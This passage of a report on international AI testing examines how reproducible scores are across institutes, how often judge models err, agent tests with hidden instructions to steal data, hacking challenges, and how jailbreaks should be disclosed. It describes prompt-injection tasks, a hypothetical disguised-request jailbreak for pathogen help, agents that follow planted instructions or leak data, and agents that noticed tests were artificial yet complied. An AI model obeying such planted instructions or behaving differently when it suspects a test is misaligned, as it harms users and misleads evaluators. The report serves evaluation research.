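A better method is to compare the two laboratories question by question. A score of 94.8% means about 69 wrong answers, and 96.4% means about 48. Suppose the model got 30 questions wrong in both laboratories, 39 in London only and 18 in Washington only. If the results differed only by chance, each of these last 57 questions would have been equally likely to be the one London or Washington got wrong, and a split as uneven as 39 to 18 would be rare. This method gives an E of about 1.4 instead of 1.0. The 30 is hypothetical, but the institutes had exchanged logs and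 could have counted the real number.

The worked examples are the most likely cause of the remaining gap. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples and scored 0.2 points apart, while the British score was lower.

The SQuAD scores show a bigger problem with the ± figures. Between the American and British results, E is about 19 or 9, depending on what ± means. Each institute's margin covers only chance and leaves out the choice of prompt, which mattered far more. Metrologists distinguish *repeatability*, how closely one laboratory's results agree when it repeats a test, from *reproducibility*, how closely different laboratories' results do. The standard deviation of the three SQuAD scores, 4.7 points, is an estimate of reproducibility, though three laboratories are too few for a firm one. Someone who saw only one of these scores should have allowed for an error of perhaps nine points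 either way, rather than the stated 0.3 or 0.4.

### Ten languages and a lenient judge

In the second exercise, institutes from nine of the Network's members tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, behave as safely in other languages as in English. The fullest account is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (10 February 2025).

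The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these, some only in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third model judged every answer, and then people who knew the language judged it too.

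Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and resistance to jailbreaking was weakest. The Japanese team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

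A prompt-by-prompt comparison of the Korean team's results shows 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages. In 98 of them, that language was Korean. If the languages were equally vulnerable, the expected number would be about 64, give or take 11. The difference is much too large to be chance, though the 127 cases are not fully independent if some come from the same prompt given to both models.

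Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem was meant to invite copyright infringement, but the annotator for Cantonese worked in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired in 2016. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so a Cantonese safety score for that model would partly measure its safety in English.

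The human judges also disagreed with one another. The Korean institute's four reviewers often differed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. When a French answer and its English counterpart had the same content, the French annotator might reject the French one for giving usable instructions while the English annotator accepted the English one as too vague to use. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth came from the evaluators.

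#### What a 90% agreement can hide

The judge model's verdicts differed from people's in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The judge model's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In a French test, a model was instructed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge model classed the secret as kept, although the reply contained the password.

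The Japanese results show why an overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of a judge. The team compared the judge with human annotators on 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
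| Agreement on whether the answer was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people about 95% of the time on Model 2 but missed nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers. Agreement was still high because most answers were acceptable, so even a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with people 92.5% of the time.

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for this. If two judges agree on a share pₒ of cases and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, given how often each of them rejects an answer, then

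κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the Japanese results on Model 1, pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is about 0.74, so kappa is 0.62. For Model 2, kappa is 0.52.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 of the verdicts given by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reports an average kappa of 0.64 as good alignment, but the Japanese judge had almost the same kappa and missed half of Model 1's harmful answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable because *IndicSafe* used four labels instead of two. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found better agreement on a simple choice between safe and unsafe, with kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, so judges can evidently do well in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual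 Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to have people check at least a sample in each language, which is sensible given how much the rates vary.

A laboratory that knows its judge's error rate can partly correct for it. The Japanese judge rejected 41 of Model 1's 400 answers, or about 10%, and caught about half of the bad ones, so about 20% of the answers were bad. But a correction based on one model does not work for another. For Model 2, the same correction would give a rate of 5.4%, but people found 7.5%.

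The annotators in this exercise could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. The Japanese team recommended hiding both. If the judge's verdicts swayed some annotators, the real error rates were higher than the published ones.

### Agents in nine languages

The Network published its third exercise on 17 July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). This time the institutes tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both in detail.

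In Singapore's strand, two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests involving a file or website that contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third kind was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

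Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across the languages. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%.

Chance alone makes these scores quite uncertain. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54/156), or 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of tasks were independent, the margin for the difference would be about 11 points, so a gap of 9.7 could be chance. Because the Farsi tasks are translations of the English ones, comparing the results task by task would be a better test. Running the same tasks in nine languages also does not give the precision of 1,404 separate tasks, because a flaw in one task's design is repeated in all nine versions.

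Each language also had only one run. The French institute's contribution gives Model A's English pass rate as 60% instead of 57%, a difference of about five tasks, possibly because the institute handled unclassifiable cases differently.

#### Why a fail was not always dangerous

An agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or could not operate a tool, so Model A did not necessarily do something harmful in the other 54% of tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because a simulated tool did not work like the real one. The simulated GitHub search, for example, did not accept GitHub's usual search commands.

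Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both models followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which annotated the Farsi results, thought the models were worse at following the instructions in Farsi, since they also failed to operate many more tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Some agents seemed to notice that the tasks were artificial. One obeyed an instruction to invent a false identity and apply for a social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The annotators found at least seven such cases in English. The agent's pass rate does not show whether it would have done the same with a real government form.

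#### Judging a whole sequence of actions

The institutes used two judge models, and both did worse than the judge in the second exercise. Model C disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23–41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Both judges disagreed with the annotators most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

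The judges tended to be too lenient, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people. In some tasks, an agent began carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the task, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

Part of the rise in disagreement may come from a better procedure, since the institutes had taken the Japanese team's advice and kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. But judging was also harder, because a judge now had to follow a series of actions instead of reading one answer.

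Errors of this size can greatly distort an agent's measured pass rate. If all of Model C's disagreements were failures that it wrongly passed, an agent with a true pass rate of 46% would be scored at 69%. Seah and colleagues found mistakes in both directions, so the actual distortion was smaller, but a certifier could not safely rely on either judge alone.

The French institute noticed that the instructions to the judges were needlessly hard. Judges had to decide whether a task was malicious before rating the agent, although the testers already knew which tasks were malicious. In one case, a judge treated a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as an ordinary request, a mistake it would have been very unlikely to make if the instructions had identified the task as malicious. The institute wrote simpler instructions and tried them on another model.

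### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench (40 at a professional level) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The testers first agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts at each challenge, and at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. They combined the results in a statistical model to estimate each setting's effect, allowing for differences between challenges.

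The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference to the models' success rates on hacking challenges. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%.

Raising the temperature made Model E perform worse but hardly affected Model F. On Intercode, when the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its score fell by 39%. Model F probably held steady because its other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. The list of key findings wrongly attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. The charts and the statistical analysis both show that the decline was in Model E.

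A Korean side experiment on fraud and data leaks tried eleven temperature settings from 0 to 1 on Model A and found that temperature made no significant difference. The effect therefore depends on the model and perhaps on the task, so testers cannot assume that a setting that was harmless in one exercise will be harmless in another.

**Token budget.** Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. For both models, 1 million tokens would have been enough for nearly every success. Model E used its whole budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, mostly by repeating itself, while Model F tended to stop early. More capable models may make better use of a large budget, so UK AISI advises testers to find the point of diminishing returns again with a comparable model before each evaluation.

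**Number of attempts.** The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repeating the challenges was still essential. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges on some attempts but not on others, and Model E solved 39 inconsistently. With only one attempt per challenge, each model's result on about half of the challenges would have depended on chance.

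**Prompts and tools.** Changing the agent's instructions had no significant effect, in contrast to the nine-point gap on SQuAD in the first exercise. Removing a tool also had little effect, because the agents found alternatives. Without the tool for running Python programs, they ran Python from the command line, though this used many times more tokens.

The testers also read the transcripts and found faults in the test. The instructions for one Intercode challenge referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another challenge required a file from the internet that the agents could not access from the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Some of those challenges could still be solved another way, but the scores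 probably understate what the models could do.

These results show how one score changes with the settings. They do not measure how much laboratories differ, because the three institutes shared a set-up and divided the variations among themselves.

According to UK AISI, the Network's members had agreed by February 2026 that evaluators should report uncertainty and describe their methods so that others can repeat them. By then two members, South Korea and Singapore, had run their own exercise, which came closer to a true interlaboratory comparison.

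### The same scenarios in South Korea and Singapore

The two institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. The first results were published in January in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The institutes agreed on 11 scenarios, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute then built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs.

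Each scenario had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some covered correctness and others covered safety, such as whether an email contained an access key. A run was a full success only if it met all the criteria.

| | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: fully correct and fully safe | 39% (43 of 109) | 8% (9 of 110) |
| Model B: fully correct and fully safe | 14% (15 of 110) | 3% (3 of 104) |
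| Model C: fully correct and fully safe | 2% (2 of 97) | 0% (0 of 69) |
| Model A: safety criteria met | 84% | 79% |
| Model C: safety criteria met | 64% | 60% |
| Model C: safety criteria that never came into play | 26% | 82% |

Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, but their scores for the best one, Model A, were 31 points apart. A buyer would have picked Model A using either institute's results, but a certifier who required full success in at least 30% of runs would have passed it in Singapore and failed it in South Korea.

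For Model A, E is about 2.9 if every run counts as an independent observation. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to have similar results. If they were identical, each institute would have only 11 independent observations, and E would fall to about 0.9. Both institutes used the same scenarios, which tends to raise E, as it did with GSM8K. The best check would be to see whether Singapore's score was higher on nearly every scenario.

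The institutes attribute the gap to differences in test setup and in scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and a second model that played the customer. In South Korea's version, the agent had to decide to consult the customer, as if using a tool. Both institutes limited the number of turns in each run, and the two designs may have used up turns at different rates.

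The all-or-nothing score magnifies such differences. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all ten in 35% of runs. If a clumsier set-up lowers the 90% to 80%, the agent will meet all ten in only 11% of runs. This helps explain why Model A's rates of full success differed so much between the two places, even though it met nearly the same share of safety criteria in both.

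Model C shows the opposite danger, that similar scores can be mistaken for a successful replication. Its safety scores were 64% and 60%, but in South Korea it usually failed so early that 82% of the safety criteria never applied. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. The South Korean score is based on 47 judgments and Singapore's on 293. The institutes were right to publish the share of criteria that did not apply, because the safety score is misleading without it.

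People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge model on 6–7% of correctness verdicts and, at both institutes, 18% of safety verdicts. The specific yes-or-no criteria probably reduced disagreement on correctness. On safety, the judge sometimes recorded a leak when an agent had read sensitive data but not passed it on. That error was too strict, whereas judging in the Network's exercises was too lenient, so testers cannot assume that a judge's mistakes always favour the model being tested.

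Baek, Noh and colleagues published the full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in June 2026. It covered 12 tasks, and no agent was fully correct and fully safe across all of them. In one of Singapore's scenarios, two models did the job perfectly in every run but never handled the data safely, so a test that measured only task completion would have given them full marks. In a few runs, the model playing the customer slipped out of its role and offered to help the agent.

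Baek and colleagues treat the differences between the two environments as part of the design, since a weakness that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of either one. This design is good for confirming that agents leak data but less good for explaining why the scores differed, because the institutes varied many things at once. They could learn more about the causes by exchanging one part at a time, for instance by running Singapore's scaffolding in South Korea's environment.

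### Commercial testers and real products

Singapore has also tried joint testing with companies. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 paired specialist testing firms with products such as Changi Airport's virtual assistant.

The AI Verify Foundation concluded from the pilot that testers should work out which risks matter for the particular product and examine the steps inside a system as well as its final output. It also concluded that they should use judge models with care and have people check them. These lessons fit well with what the institutes found. In July 2025 the foundation and IMDA followed the pilot with a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which again brings together companies and testers.

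The pilot's design suited its purpose of learning how to test real products. But because each pairing had its own product and its own test, the pilot could not show whether another firm would have reached the same conclusion about the airport assistant. To find out, the organisers could give one product to two or three firms, ask each for a result before it sees the others', and publish the range of results. Given the 31-point gap between two government institutes that had planned their scenarios together, it would be surprising if commercial testers working separately agreed much more closely.

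## How partners share results, and what law and secrecy prevent

The institutes in the joint exercises could send one another complete logs because the models were already public. A laboratory that finds a way to make a company's newest model explain how to grow a pathogen has to be more careful. The company needs the exact prompts to fix the problem, but a terrorist could use them too. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, but the companies' lawyers may be unsure what competitors can legally tell one another.

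### What belongs in a report

Canada's guidance on reporting is part of a series of posts by members of the Network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the government department that houses Canada's AI safety institute) asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to cover five things in every report. For the invented test of customer-service agents, they could look like this:

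| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | To find out whether an attacker who sends emails can obtain another customer's account number |
| Method | 300 emails, 100 of them with hidden instructions; a program searched the replies, and a person checked 50 of its verdicts |
| What the laboratory tested | Six named agents, in the versions on sale on 1 March, with all filters on |
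| Uncertainty and limits | A margin of error for each score; English only; the attacker could not learn from failures |
| Conflicts of interest | The companies' association paid for the test |

Without the margins of error, readers could mistake a chance difference for a real one. In ISED's example, a model that gets 87 of 100 questions right is not clearly better than one that gets 83.

Evaluators may have to withhold dangerous test data (such as questions and answers about making weapons), working attacks, and private test items that could end up in training data if published. ISED suggests replacing dangerous data with a description of how the evaluators created and checked the dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples. If evaluators publish only some of their private items, a model that does much better on the published items than on the withheld ones has probably trained on the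 published ones. Evaluators disagree about how much to hold back. ISED says that holding back only a few items is likely to achieve little, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training questions.

ISED also recommends preparing different versions of the results for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted bodies can get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need full details of the weaknesses. The guidance has no timetable and does not mention rival developers as recipients.

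Evaluators who decide what to leave out of a public report could use that discretion to hide a poor test or an embarrassing result. They could reduce suspicion by stating what kind of material they left out and why. A second institute could also read the full report and confirm that the public version is fair.

### One weakness, several developers

Suppose a government laboratory finds that company A's chatbot gives detailed help with growing a pathogen when the request is disguised as a page from a scientist's notebook. The trick works in 60 of 100 attempts. It also works on two open-weight models from other developers, so the chatbots of companies B and C may well have the same weakness. The laboratory repeats the attack from a new account and asks a biologist to confirm that the answers would really help someone. It could then tell people in this order:

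| Who | When | What they need | What the laboratory withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | The same day | All prompts and answers, the model version, the settings and the success rate | Nothing |
| Companies B and C | Within two days | The trick, with enough sample prompts to test their own models | Company A's name and details of its safeguards |
| The regulator | Within two days | How serious the harm could be, which products are affected, and whether anyone has used the trick | The prompts, unless it has experts who can use them |
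| Other AI safety institutes | Within a week | The method, so that they can add it to their own tests | Company A's trade secrets |
| The public | After the repair, or after a fixed deadline | The product, the seriousness of the problem, the dates, and whether the repair worked | The trick and the prompts |

Company A would probably object to the second row and prefer to finish its repair before sharing, because each extra recipient could leak a working attack on its product. But in the meantime, anyone who discovers the attack independently can use it on B's and C's customers. Two days seems a fair compromise if repairs are quick, as when OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

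The laboratory's non-disclosure agreement with company A could bar it from sharing anything it learned during the test, including an attack method that works on other companies' models. The partners should therefore agree on an exception before testing starts. For instance, the laboratory could be allowed to share an attack method after 48 hours, provided it doesn't name the company.

After company A repairs the chatbot, the laboratory tests it again. If the attack fails 100 times out of 100, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Company A may also have blocked only the original wording, so the laboratory should try variations. Nobody can repair the copies of the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason never to publish the attack.

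The regulator may also receive an incident report from company A if the law requires one. That would not help B and C unless the regulator passed the warning on.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

If companies B and C belong to the Frontier Model Forum, company A could warn them directly. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 on sharing three kinds of information. In the example, the notebook trick would be a *vulnerability*. Evidence that a particular group was trying to get around the safeguards would be a *threat*. The discovery that the model can explain how to grow the pathogen would be a *capability of concern*, a category that also includes hacking and autonomous behaviour.

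All the member firms signed the agreement, but sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Company A could therefore keep the trick to itself. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot see whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

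The agreement also leaves out some major developers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was not a member. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, according to its *Progress Update*.

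The same update reports that members have shared information about security flaws, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols. It also says the agreement helped the Forum develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. It does not give the number of warnings or an example of a company that fixed a model because of one.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The International Center for Law & Economics, which cites this report, adds that the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Companies have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, so their cooperation on this is weaker evidence that they would warn a rival about a jailbreak.

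### What competitors may agree on

The companies' uncertainty comes from antitrust law, which protects competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it applies to AI developers in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification.

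Agreeing on a test or a technical standard is usually much safer than agreeing to limit output, because every company can still sell its product and buyers can compare the results. The danger grows as the agreement starts to determine what companies release:

| What the companies do | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use a common test and publish the scores | Low | Nobody has to withhold a product, though a test designed to exclude a rival would be another matter |
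| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low | The warning limits nobody's sales, provided that the companies do not also exchange prices or launch plans |
| Decide separately to stop work on a model that fails a test | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, who tells them when to pause | Medium | One company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Promise one another to pause | High | A court may treat the promise as an agreement to limit output |

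The last three rows are versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make such a pause effective are also evidence that competitors made an agreement.

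Companies cannot count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of paying three times the loss in damages, and of years of litigation even if the company eventually wins.

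Companies A, B and C can therefore share the notebook trick, and each can decide on its own to take its chatbot offline. They would run a much greater antitrust risk if they agreed that none of them would bring its chatbot back until all three had a fix. If a law required them to withdraw the chatbots, most of that risk would disappear, because they would be complying with the law and not with an agreement among themselves.

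Official guidance is scarce. The antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. The think tank wants the new guidelines to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of whether a proposed plan is legal. ProMarket recommends this procedure partly because a safety coalition could become a front for a cartel.

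### The lawsuit and the requests for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day.

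Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through these public statements, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

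The plaintiffs' best evidence is that four direct competitors endorsed a slowdown within a day. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But a company can support an idea publicly without promising a competitor to carry it out, and talks about safety need not include a promise to slow down. The claim of an agreement looks weak if it rests only on the public statements, though a private exchange about release dates would make it much stronger. No ruling appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

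The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Lehane said that OpenAI did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, and Altman said the work could begin without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would let companies slow development together, which is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver. The phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

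Two other senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, had already introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies exchange information and help one another test for listed risks, including biological and cyber weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and theft by certain foreign countries. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

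As a safeguard, the bill would require a company that relied on the exemption to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a joint delay likely to increase overall risk, perhaps because less careful developers would catch up. But the notices would be secret, so customers might never learn why several products were late. The exemption also would not cover most of what a buyer wants from a certificate, such as evidence that a refund agent works reliably.

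In September a person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. In the same report, carried by Claims Journal, Bloomberg said any such proposal had a slim chance of passing in 2026.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts considered whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate releases for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance, while at least one was open to an exemption. One expert thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. A third, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies trade competition against safety at all.

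The Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and did not say how many took each side, so their answers should be read as informed opinions rather than a poll. It also asked about slowing releases, which is the hardest case. Experts who oppose an exemption for that could still have little objection to a common test.

### Classified results and China

Classified results would be hard to share even if antitrust law changed. If the American government found the notebook trick during classified tests, it might be unable to give the prompts to a developer's uncleared staff or to most foreign institutes. It could warn Britain, Canada and Australia through Five Eyes channels, but Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which are also members of the Network, are not in the Five Eyes. The government could write an unclassified summary for them, but they might not be able to reproduce the attack from it.

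China is outside the Network, so a laboratory that found the same weakness in a Chinese model would have no Chinese institute to notify through it and would have to contact the developer directly. An American laboratory might hesitate to send that developer a working attack, given that Schiff and Banks want companies to share information partly to protect their models from Chinese competitors.

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).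 None of these countries belongs to the Network.

Published summaries of the agreement contain little about standards and nothing about joint testing. Xinhua describes general aims, including AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) is the most specific account, published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the signatories belong. It lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI among the new organisation's main functions.

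Harmonised standards could eventually lead to shared tests, but the organisation might also develop standards that compete with those of ISO and IEC. China and the United States belong to both bodies, so a test method that ISO and IEC adopted could reach laboratories in both countries. The laboratories could then compare methods without exchanging dangerous prompts.

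## How a tester's independence and competence are established

A laboratory that receives another's test report often cannot repeat the test because it has no access to the model, so it has to judge the tester instead. The tester needs enough skill to get the right answer and no strong reason to report a different one. Older industries check skill through accreditation, which AI testing has barely begun to use. They have been less successful at removing testers' reasons to distort results, as a field experiment on Indian factories showed.

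### How a test result crosses a border

In January 2026 the Laboratory Accreditation Scheme of Malaysia (2026) issued a certificate listing the software tests that one laboratory is competent to run. They cover qualities such as reliability, security and usability. Suppose a shop in Canada asks this laboratory to test its refund software. The shop has never heard of the laboratory, but it can rely on a chain of checks:

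1. Malaysia's accreditation body assesses the laboratory. Its experts watch the staff at work, inspect the records, and come back periodically.
2. Accreditation bodies from other countries assess Malaysia's. They organise this through a regional group, here the one for the Asia-Pacific region, APAC.
3. A worldwide body evaluates the regional group. Without its recognition, the group could not offer its members international acceptance, according to IAAC's *International Recognition* (IAAC is the group for the Americas).
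4. Canada's accreditation body has signed the same worldwide arrangement, so the shop can treat the report like one from an accredited Canadian laboratory.

The worldwide body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced ILAC and IAF on 1 January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations* explains that ILAC dealt with the accreditation of laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF with that of certifiers. ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* reports that the two voted to merge in 2019, nearly two decades after setting up their separate recognition arrangements. The merged organisation has a single arrangement covering everything the old ones did, according to IAF (2026). UKAS, the British accreditation body, sums up the principle as "accredited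 once, accepted everywhere" and says that existing accreditations remain valid during the changeover.

Accreditation bodies accept one another's work, but regulators don't have to. OSHA, for example, still decides for itself which laboratories may approve workplace equipment such as an office coffee maker. European Union law goes further than agreements between accreditation bodies. When the French accreditation body accredited CLR Labs, a biometrics laboratory, an EU regulation gave the laboratory's assessments recognition in the other member states, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*.

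Accreditation also covers only the listed tests, so the Malaysian laboratory's certificate would not show that the laboratory can determine whether a chatbot helps people make weapons.

### What the standards require

Accreditation bodies assess testers against international standards. Four of them matter most for AI:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent and impartial staff; methods that demonstrably suit their purpose; an estimate of uncertainty; records good enough to repeat the test; comparison with other laboratories where possible |
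| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Nobody who evaluated the product may make the decision to certify it; the certifier may not design the product or advise on it; continuing checks where the certifier's mark stays on the product |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | No consulting on a client's management system; a first audit in two stages; yearly checks; a new full audit every three years |
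| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Certifiers of AI management systems | Everything in ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus auditors who understand AI and enough time for them to do the work |

A firm that tests a bank's chatbot, certifies the chatbot, and certifies the bank's procedures for managing AI needs to meet all four of these. A certifier that meets only the last two has shown that it can audit procedures, but it may never have tested a model.

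The standards contain substantial requirements for impartiality, but these mostly apply to the tester's own organisation, such as who signs the certificate and what else the firm may sell. The client can still choose the tester, pay it and replace it the following year.

### What AI testing lacks

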